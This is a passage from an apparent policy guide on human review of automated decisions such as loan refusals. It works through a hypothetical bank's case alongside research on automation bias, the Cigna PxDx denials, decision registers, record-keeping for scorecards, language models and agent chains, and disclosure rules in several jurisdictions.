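To measure either, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for wrong advice. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake alone also misses the error. Being more sceptical of the software wouldn't help that reviewer, but more evidence or more knowledge of lending would. Calder Bank could tell the two problems apart only if its reviewers recorded a first judgement before seeing the output.

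The rate at which reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they correct its errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. This may well be automation bias, but perfect reviewers would produce the same figure if the system were right 95% of the time.

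Regulators give under-reliance less attention than over-reliance, but it may be more common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review of the research by Hemmer and colleagues that reached this conclusion, but notes that context matters a good deal.

People also become less vigilant when the errors they are looking for are rare, according to the EDPS. If so, c falls as the software improves, and the first row of the table is too optimistic. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the related problem of asking operators to check a machine that was brought in because it does the task better than they do.

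### Experiments on hiring, lending, medicine and law

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an experiment on decisions like the one Palmer faced. It asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

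The 528 applicants were real people who had taken part a few months earlier. The proxy for job performance was how many sets of four numbers they could add up in five minutes. The proxy for repaying a loan was how much they chose to send back after receiving money and investing it at a profit.

The researchers trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and similar facts, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a generic model, a fair model or no model. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told the people using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

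Despite that warning, professionals given the generic models followed them as readily as others followed the fair ones. Professionals without advice tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with a fair model and turned into discrimination against women with a generic one. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues say they found algorithm aversion, although the professionals picked up the software's biases, which looks like automation bias. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whether fair or generic, but those who had advice earned no more than those who had none. They ignored much of the useful information in the software's output.

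The stakes were a few euros, and adding numbers for five minutes is not much like a job, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a real bank. The follow-up interviews are perhaps more worrying for a bank. The 13 professionals interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of what was fair.

A University of Washington experiment also found that people passed on the software's bias. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants had no advice in the first round, then received neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated these recommendations to control the amount of bias.

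Expertise gives reviewers only limited protection against machine errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tested people who reviewed default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant fails to respond to a claim. The AI tool alone was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement they had to check. Reviewers who used the tool accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they generally did better than the tool or unassisted reviewers. Checking specific requirements one at a time may have helped, because it is easier than judging whether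 a whole decision seems right.

### What the averages say

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how much individual results vary.

People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a loan decision does.

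The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study illustrate the difference. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time:

- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%.
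- In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

The AI's error rate, e, was 27% in both tasks. In the bird task, the final error rate fell to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In the hotel task, it rose to 31%, so people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. For Calder Bank, this makes a reviewer's skill in lending more important than any general instruction to be sceptical.

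*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which makes the loss less certain.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. Frontier AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some errors probably remain.

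The results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average shows how a particular bank's underwriters would perform. The averages do give reason to doubt that adding a person to good software will make its decisions more accurate.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Unlike participants in the experiments, reviewers in practice may not look at the cases at all. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 75,000 hours if each case had taken 15 minutes.

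Cigna's PxDx system compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers that treatment necessary. If they do not match, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed off denials in batches without opening patient files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

A reviewer who approves everything corrects no errors and introduces none, so c and f are both zero and the error rate doesn't change. The reporting gives no count of wrong denials, so Cigna's error rate can't be calculated from it. But Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal, so most of its errors would have gone uncorrected.

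One patient who did appeal was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna had refused to pay for his $350 blood test because it was "not medically necessary", although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This case shows that an internal review can repeat the original mistake, but not how often this happened.

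Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and leads to denials that make up less than 1% of all claims. The check takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and a physician can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

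Most of Cigna's defence concerns how much harm a wrong denial does. Cigna has a point there, because a refused $350 bill is less serious than refused surgery. But the defence does not explain what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds. According to ProPublica, Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members'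 interests, went ahead for at least some of the others. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's own rules, which required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was needed. An organisation that promises human involvement can therefore be sued over that promise, whatever the law on automated decisions requires.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether the denials were automated decisions depends on what the doctors added, and the label makes little difference.

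The case is more than three years old but still at an early stage. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

### Which remedies have worked

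In studies, people were less likely to over-rely on software when they decided before seeing its output, were paid for independent judgement, or experienced its failures in training. The evidence that explanations help is mixed, and confidence scores have not reliably helped.

**Judging first.** *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which summarises earlier research, reports that over-reliance can fall when people must make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice. The effect is harder to achieve when someone has requested the review. Calder Bank could hide Palmer's score and the software's reasons from the reviewer, but the reviewer would still know that the software had refused her, because otherwise she would not have asked for a review. The bank could make the outcome less obvious by mixing some approved applications into the queue, though this would add work.

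People often accept AI advice because checking it takes effort and brings them no reward. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that paying people for independent decisions significantly reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI.

Workplace incentives often discourage careful review. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare data to find supposed overpayments. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

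Making reviewers answerable to someone may help, depending on whom they answer to. The professionals in the JRC experiment already felt answerable to their employers, which made them less willing to challenge unfair policies. The EDPS suggests having a second person check important decisions, either after the first reviewer or independently at the same time, but gives no figures for how many more errors this would catch.

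**Training.** The EDPS cites research on industrial process control which found that directly exposing trainees to failures reduced automation bias. A general warning seems less effective, since participants in the JRC experiment who knew that their software could discriminate still followed it. The EDPS also describes airport security software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they missed one. This keeps them alert and gives them the feedback that the JRC professionals said they lacked. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of its own experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, although the experiment did not test this.

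In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, but the researchers caution that this may reflect other features of those experiments.

Explanations can also do harm. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations accompanied by limited but easily understood explanations significantly reduced the clinicians' accuracy. But the EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose work suggests that explanations can reduce over-reliance if the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on whether it makes errors easier to check or merely makes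 the output more convincing. Even if an explanation doesn't help the reviewer, Palmer still needs one to challenge the refusal.

Time pressure can make automation bias worse, but there is limited evidence that slowing reviewers down helps. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites research in which transparent, multi-step workflows reduced over-reliance but risked creating under-reliance.

That trade-off can cancel the benefit. Suppose a slower process raised c from 40% to 60% and f from 2% to 4%. With software that is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers would fix 30 errors per 1,000 cases but add 38, and the error rate would rise to 5.8%. Anyone testing a remedy should measure both c and f, because a drop in over-reliance does not by itself show that reviewers make fewer errors overall.

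### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used evidence of this kind to argue that people mostly cannot do the checking that such policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies therefore do harm, because officials who expect someone to catch the mistakes adopt flawed software that they might otherwise have rejected.

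The EDPS shares much of this concern. It warns that organisations may skip thorough testing because they expect human checks to find any defects. It also wants institutional safeguards, such as public evaluation and approval before a system is used. It says systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned.

Calder Bank's figures make Green's argument hard to dismiss. Its reviewers corrected 18 of 300 wrong refusals. A software change that prevented one in ten wrong refusals would spare 30 people, including some who would never have complained. If managers treated the review desk as a reason not to make that change, the desk would leave applicants worse off overall.

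There are good replies to Green, but they support a narrower kind of review than the one Green attacked. They apply best when a person reconsiders a decision because someone has objected to it, and they hold even if that person is generally no more accurate than the software.

A review can bring in facts the software never had. Suppose 30 of the software's 50 errors per 1,000 cases came from missing information, such as a dentist's appointment that made a warehouse worker seem late. A reviewer with only the software's data would have no basis for correcting those 30, so c, the share of errors corrected, could hardly exceed 40%. With evidence from the people affected, the reviewer could correct those errors too.

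The JRC experiment could not test this, because the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same facts about each applicant. In the interviews, the professionals said their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them do. The 2024 meta-analysis did not examine the effect of extra information either. Van Terheyden's case partly supports the reply, since the doctor who overturned the denial had read the medical record and the software had only matched codes. But a Cigna doctor had already consulted van Terheyden's records and upheld the denial, so a reviewer who has the facts may still not use them well.

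Review also gives people a hearing. Palmer may reasonably want someone to listen and respond to her points, even if the decision stays the same. The experiments offer almost no evidence on this, because they measure things like accuracy and speed. Nobody in the JRC experiment could object to a rejection. Researchers would have to ask the people affected how much a hearing is worth, and compare those who had a real review with those who only got a polite letter. A hearing before someone who cannot or will not change the decision may be worse than none, since it takes up the person's time and raises false hopes.

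The last argument for human review is that it makes someone responsible. A court can ask a reviewer what they read and why they agreed with the software, as the Amsterdam judges in effect asked about Uber's staff. None of the experiments tests whether this makes organisations behave better, and the Cigna case suggests that a reviewer's signature alone achieves little. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's denial letter denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

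Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats and cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. If Calder Bank gave its reviewers two minutes per case and then disciplined them for missing errors, the fault would lie with the managers who set that limit.

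## Which decisions the service covers and what it records about each

A shared service can review an automated decision only if it knows that the organisation makes that kind of decision and someone has kept the facts of the case. It therefore needs a decision register, which lists the kinds of automated decision the organisation makes, such as refusing personal loans, and a decision record for each case.

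### Finding the decisions

Business units are more likely to overlook scores, rankings and filters than software that refuses people outright, because when an employee takes the last step, people think of that employee as the decision-maker.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 federal institutions and covers partial as well as full automation. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, automation is partial if the system gives an officer a score, recommendation or summary while the officer is deciding, or if it settles one step in a series. The guide's examples include software that sorts applications by complexity and software that picks which job applicants reach the interview.

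Under the guide, the directive covers systems that replace or assist human judgement. It does not cover a rule that limits a programme to adults because a regulation requires it, nor does it cover spam filters or checks for empty boxes on a form. A pilot is covered once its results contribute to decisions about real people.

Calder Bank would do well to use this broad test for its register even where the law is narrower. Recording a decision that turns out to carry no legal duties takes a few minutes, but if a decision is left out, nobody can ask the service to review it.

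The search can start with existing paperwork, which is how Canada assembled the first version of its public register of government AI systems. The sources included impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Calder Bank could use its data protection assessments, software invoices and complaints. But this would miss any system that nobody had written about, such as a ranking tool that one manager subscribed to without telling anybody.

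The bank would probably find more automated decisions by collecting every letter, email and screen message that refuses or withdraws something, and asking how it chose the recipients. Suppose the card team sends letters cutting customers' credit limits. An analyst signs off each batch, but the names come from a weekly report of customers whose risk score has fallen below a set figure, and the analyst has never removed a name. Under the definition used here, this is an automated decision, even though the team might call it a report.

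### Classifying them

The register should have one entry per decision, not one per system. The same risk score might lead to a loan refusal, a lower credit limit and a place on a marketing list, with very different effects on the customer. For each entry, the service records how the decision affects the person, what a human contributes before the decision takes effect, what kinds of data the software uses and where the people affected live.

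Part of Calder Bank's register might look like this:

| Decision | Effect on the person | Human involvement | Data | Place | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a personal loan | No loan from this bank | None | Income, debts, credit bureau data | UK | UK safeguards, including human review |
| Cutting a credit limit | Less credit, perhaps at short notice | Analyst approves a list unread | Risk score, card use | UK and Colorado | UK safeguards; Colorado's duties probably apply too |
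| Freezing an account for suspected fraud | Cannot pay rent or wages | Investigator studies the file first | Transactions | UK | Outside the UK safeguards while the investigator really decides; check regularly |
| Sifting job applications | No interview | Recruiter reads the top 40 | CVs, which may mention health | UK | UK safeguards for everyone below the top 40; check the rules on sensitive data |
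| Choosing who sees a savings advert | Very little | None | Account balance | UK | Keep on the register; no review |

A change in any column can change how the service treats a decision. If the card team's analyst began to study each case and overrule the score, the UK safeguards would no longer apply to the credit limits, but Colorado's duties probably still would.

### Canada's impact levels

A decision's effect is the hardest of these questions to answer consistently, and Canada scores it numerically. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire that departments complete at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 points and questions about impact for up to 52. The rest cover the project,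 the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The score as a percentage of 169 determines the system's impact level.

| Level | Score | Impact | Typical effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
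| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

The score bands are current, but the last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Canada kept the four levels when it amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to strengthen transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by the consultancy Button, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for complying with the amended version.

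Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. Suppose Calder Bank assessed its loan software this way and scored 88 risk points, or 52%, which is Level III. If the bank also earned at least 62 points for its precautions, its risk score would fall to 74.8, or 44%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text, the bank would then no longer need a person to make the final decision.

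The deduction makes some sense, since the precautions include audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. But consulting more people before launching the software doesn't make the bank's refusal any less serious for Palmer. The total can also hide a severe effect. A system with full marks for impact and type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, and be rated Level II. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department could get a lower risk score by knowing less about its software.

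Low impact levels are still worth recording. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model used to manage employment insurance work, produced with an older version of the tool, list it at Level I with 30 risk points. At that level the department did not have to give notice or arrange a peer review. But the order in which officials handle claims can matter a great deal to someone waiting for money.

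A private organisation could set the level using only Canada's questions about how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Calder Bank might put the loan refusal at Level II, because Palmer can apply again or go to another lender. A wrongly frozen account could belong at Level III if the customer missed a rent payment and lost their home.

### Palmer's decision record

Calder Bank's software estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay and converts it into a score out of 700. A higher score means a lower risk, and the pass mark is 600. Palmer scored 542, which is 58 points short.

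| Factor | What the software used | Source | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | Bureau credit score, with three late payments on one card | Credit bureau | 180 of 260 |
| Credit utilisation | £2,340 owed on cards with a combined limit of £5,200 (45%) | Credit bureau | 130 of 180 |
| Time with employer | Seven years of self-employment | Application form | 92 of 110 |
| Loan-to-income | £9,000 loan against £36,000 annual income (25%) | Application form | 140 of 150 |
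| **Total** | | | **542 of 700** |

The full decision record puts these figures in context:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refusal of a £9,000 personal loan; register entry "personal loans, UK" |
| Inputs and sources | The form as submitted, the bureau's reply as received, and the values in the table above |
| System version | Scorecard 4.2 |
| Rule version | Lending rules, September 2026 |
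| Output | 542 |
| Threshold | 600 |
| Reasons | Payment history; credit utilisation |
| Human actions | None before the decision |
| Timestamps | Application received 12 October 2026, 10:42:16; bureau reply 10:42:17; decision 10:42:18; outcome notice sent 10:50:00 |

The record has to contain a copy of the bureau's reply, because a link to Palmer's bureau file would show only the file's current contents. If the bureau had since deleted a late payment, the reviewer could not tell why the software gave her 180 points.

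The record needs version numbers for a similar reason. Suppose the bank lowered its pass mark to 540 in November. A reviewer who saw only the new pass mark would think Palmer had passed and the refusal was a malfunction. The scorecard needs its own version number, separate from that of the lending rules, because the bank can retrain the scorecard without changing the rules.

The reasons field should contain exactly what the bank told Palmer, along with the method used to produce those reasons. Someone has to write "none" in the human actions field when there were none, because a blank could also mean that the logging failed. If Palmer asks for a review, the service adds the reviewer's name, the evidence they read and their conclusion, and leaves the original entries unchanged.

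The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for the 2025 amendment, goes a little further. It would have departments document complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which a person overrode the system, and use these records to find and correct faults. Calder Bank could do this with little extra work by filing complaints under the decision's reference number.

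### Why the record must cover the whole process

Palmer is self-employed, but the software gave her 92 points for time with an employer. More detail about her score would not explain this. Someone at the bank must have decided to count years of self-employment instead. To judge whether that was reasonable, a reviewer needs to know who decided it, why, and whether anyone tested it.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a process reviewable when an organisation keeps suitable records of both its software and its people's choices at every stage. They divide the process into four stages:

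- **Commissioning** covers the system's purpose, the assessment of its risks and what the organisation bought.
- **Model building** covers the collection and preparation of data, and the training and testing of the model.
- **Decision-making** covers the system's deployment, its use in individual cases and the consequences.
- **Investigation** covers audits and disclosure.

The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Judges usually review whether officials followed a proper process, such as considering relevant facts and ignoring irrelevant ones, rather than the merits of the outcome. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a reviewer can assess software in much the same way without understanding its inner workings. The reviewer would look at the factors the designers chose, the data they trained the model on and the information it received about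 the person.

A model explanation covers much less. It might show that late payments lowered Palmer's score more than anything else, which is useful if those payments belong to another Ruth Palmer. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several other ways for a decision to go wrong. The developers may have trained the system on biased or irrelevant data. The software may not follow the law or policy it should apply, or an employee may misread its recommendation. A statistical tool will also get some cases wrong even if everyone does their job perfectly.

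At Calder Bank, the training records might show that only 2% of the people in the scorecard's data were self-employed. The September lending rules might require staff to consider business accounts, which the software doesn't receive. Either fact would give a reviewer a good reason not to rely on the score alone, but an explanation of how the model calculated 542 wouldn't include them.

The argument is incomplete for individual reviews. A judge can usually stop after finding that the process was proper, but Palmer's reviewer has to decide whether she should get the loan. Good process records help the reviewer decide, but they aren't enough on their own. The case for keeping them also rests on legal reasoning, not on experimental evidence that reviewers with fuller records correct more errors.

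Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate recording creates privacy risks and can make the useful facts hard to find. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. Palmer's reviewer needs perhaps a page on how the scorecard treats self-employed applicants, while an auditor may want the full test report.

Calder Bank can avoid most of the duplication by storing the commissioning and model-building documents once for each version of the scorecard. Each decision record then needs only the version number, so the bank doesn't have to copy a test report into 15,000 application files a month.

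### When the supplier withholds details

An organisation that buys software may not know how the software works or when it changes. Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, departments using proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version. The government also retains the right to test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts examine it. Landau and colleagues argue that government contractors shouldn't be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

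A bank has less bargaining power than a national government, and many suppliers run the software on their own servers without giving customers a copy. Whatever access the contract gives it, the bank can store exactly what it sent, what came back and when. It can also submit the same set of, say, 200 invented applications every week. If the scores change when the bank has changed nothing, the supplier has probably changed something, and the bank can note the date in its register.

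These measures show what the system did but not why. The same problem affects data suppliers such as credit bureaus, whose scores can count as decisions in their own right under the SCHUFA judgment. If neither the bank nor the supplier can find the main factors behind a refusal, a reviewer could still assess the application from scratch, though this would cost more. Landau and colleagues conclude that some techniques may be incompatible with an effective right to challenge decisions, and that governments should not use them where people need that right. A bank could sensibly apply the same rule to its own lending.

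### When the output may not repeat

Landau and colleagues say that when someone contests a decision, the system must be able to reproduce it from the same inputs. This is easy for Palmer's scorecard, which adds up points, but harder for a large language model, whose output is usually partly random and may describe the same application differently each time. Turning the randomness down helps but doesn't always remove the variation, and the supplier may retire the model before anyone complains.

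The record has to preserve what cannot be recreated. For a language model, this means the full instructions, every document it received, the model version and settings, and the exact text it produced. If the model wrote reasons for its answer, the service should store them as part of the output, because they may be plausible without accurately describing how the model reached that answer.

Repeating the run is still a useful test of how consistent the model's decision is. Suppose a model that sifts job applications rejected a candidate, and the bank ran the same application through it 20 more times. If it rejected the candidate 11 times and accepted them 9 times, the original result was close to a coin toss, and the reviewer should give it almost no weight.

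Summaries need the same care as decisions. If a model summarised Palmer's letter for an underwriter and left out the sentence about the late payments, the underwriter would unknowingly work from an incomplete file. The record should therefore contain both the letter and the summary. Organisations can limit the problem by using language models only to extract facts from documents and leaving the decision to fixed rules, which anyone can run again.

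### When a chain of agents decides

AI agents are programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. In *The Data Use and Access Act 2025*, a commentary on the act behind the new UK rules, the law firm Burges Salmon expects agents to make it difficult for human reviewers to oversee a whole decision-making process and to prove that their involvement was meaningful.

Suppose Calder Bank used agents to process small business loan applications, and a café owner applied. One agent collects the documents, another works out the café's income, a third checks for fraud and a fourth recommends a result. The income agent mistakes £12,000 of catering payments for transfers between the owner's accounts and leaves them out. The fraud agent finds nothing wrong. The last agent correctly applies the lending rules to an income that is too low. It recommends refusal because of a mistake made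 two steps earlier.

The organisation does not have to single out one step as the decision. Canada's guide already treats a system that makes one of several contributing decisions as part of the automation. Calder Bank could enter the whole chain in its register as one decision, defined by the result that reaches the café owner, and give every step the same reference number. The record would list the steps in the order they happened and show what each agent received, which tools and data it used, and what it passed on. A design document can't replace this record, because the agents may take a different route each time.

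A reviewer could then rerun the later steps with a corrected income and see whether the result changed. If it did, the income step was decisive in this case, whatever its official purpose. The reviewer would also need a short summary of the chain, since several hundred log entries are too many to read in an hour.

Chains can also end a case without anyone noticing that a decision was made. If the first agent closed the application because a document seemed to be missing, the café owner would be denied a loan without the bank recording a refusal. The service should therefore record every case that an agent closes, pauses or sends back.

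### How long to keep the records

Colorado requires organisations to keep compliance records for at least three years. UK and EU law, by contrast, require organisations to hold no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary.

At 15,000 applications a month, a three-year archive at Calder Bank would hold 540,000 decision records, including 216,000 refusals. If 3% of refused applicants asked for a review, reviewers would use only 6,480 of those records. The rest would still contain incomes, debts and late payments that a thief could steal or another department might want for marketing.

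But deleting records early can also harm people. If the bank had deleted its records and then discovered after 18 months that the bureau had been reporting late payments against the wrong people, it would be unable to find the applicants it had wrongly refused. Deleting everything after six weeks would also make an organisation's decisions very hard to challenge, though the organisation could claim it was protecting privacy.

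Colorado's rule may not require a complete copy of every file, because the act's examples of records are about the software. An organisation will probably need some record about each person to prove that it sent the right notice and offered a review, but it seems less likely to need three years of their bank statements for this. The rules are not final, so a cautious organisation would get legal advice before deleting anything about Colorado residents.

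A reasonable compromise is to delete records in stages. For UK applicants, Calder Bank could keep everything for 12 months, then delete the original form and the bureau's full reply. It would keep the factor values, points, versions, threshold, reasons and timestamps for another two years. It could then still find everyone who had lost points for late payments, but could no longer check whether the software had misread a particular form. The bank would have to justify both periods, and should keep each scorecard's documents for as long as any decision record refers to them.

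The service must not delete the records of any case while it is under dispute. The Cigna lawsuit over bulk denials is due for trial in November 2027, more than five years after the two months of denials that ProPublica examined. A three-year deletion schedule with no pause for disputes would have erased the records of those denials in 2025.

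## What affected people must be told, and when

Calder Bank has to tell people about its automated decisions at four points. Its privacy policy describes them to the general public. Ruth Palmer should see a pre-use notice while she is applying and an outcome notice once the software has refused her, and she can then ask for a fuller explanation. Different laws are strictest at different points, so a bank that designed all its notices around one country's rules would not meet the rules elsewhere.

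### The privacy policy

Australia's new duty, which applies from 10 December, concerns only the privacy policy. Where an organisation's software falls under it, the policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds that they substantially help a person to make, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers. If Calder Bank lent money in Australia, its entry might read:

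> Our software uses your income, debts, credit history and account activity. It decides by itself whether to approve personal loans and whether to cut credit limits. It also picks out accounts for our investigators, who decide whether to freeze them.

The bank's card team might prefer to move credit limits to the last sentence, but its analyst approves the cuts without reading them, so the entry above is more accurate.

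The duty covers decisions that benefit people as well as those that harm them. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* (2026) points out that it also covers refusing or failing to decide. An application that software closes as incomplete could therefore count. The duty applies to programs that an organisation has "arranged for", including software that another company supplies. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty applies to new decisions even if the organisation collected the information years ago.

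The organisation does not generally have to publish source code or the precise workings of an algorithm, but the Australian regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), expects it to provide information that people can reasonably understand. The OAIC consulted on its guidance in May through its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) and issued a fact sheet in September.

Regulators, journalists and debt advisers are more likely than applicants to read the policy, and they can use it to find out which organisations automate which decisions. The OAIC has been checking privacy policies this year, and organisations whose policies fall short face penalties of up to A$66,000, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement*. Palmer cannot learn from a privacy policy what happened to her own application.

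### The pre-use notice

California has the most demanding rule on what people must learn beforehand. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists five things that a business must explain prominently and in plain language:

- the specific purpose of the software
- the categories of personal information that could affect its output
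- the outputs it is meant to produce
- how far people may take part in the decision
- the consumer's rights.

The business can put all this in the notice it already gives when it collects personal information, or in a separate one. Written to California's standard, Calder Bank's notice could still be short:

> Software will decide whether we offer you this loan. It calculates a score from your income, debts, credit history and time in work, and refuses applications that score below our pass mark. No member of staff takes part. If it refuses your application, you can appeal by [method] to a person who can overturn the decision. You can also ask us how the software reached its result.

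This version assumes that the bank offers an appeal instead of an opt-out. A bank that offered an opt-out would have to explain it here, because the right to opt out is of little use after the decision has been issued.

Even someone who has no right to opt out can act on the notice. Palmer might have planned to explain in a covering note that her income dips every January. If she knows that only software will read the application, she can phone the bank first or apply to a lender whose staff look at business accounts.

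Colorado's equivalent requires much less. According to ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), the organisation must give clear and conspicuous notice that it is using the software, with instructions for finding out more. A link on a job advert could be enough. The state's earlier act, which never took effect, would also have required the organisation to disclose the system's purpose, the nature of the decision and a plain description of the system.

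Colorado puts more of the detail into the outcome notice, because people's rights there begin only after an adverse decision.

### The outcome notice

Colorado gives an organisation 30 days after an adverse decision to send a notice. The notice must describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it, explain the person's rights and how to use them, and provide a simple way to request more information. The person can request details including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. The attorney general's final rules will settle the content and format.

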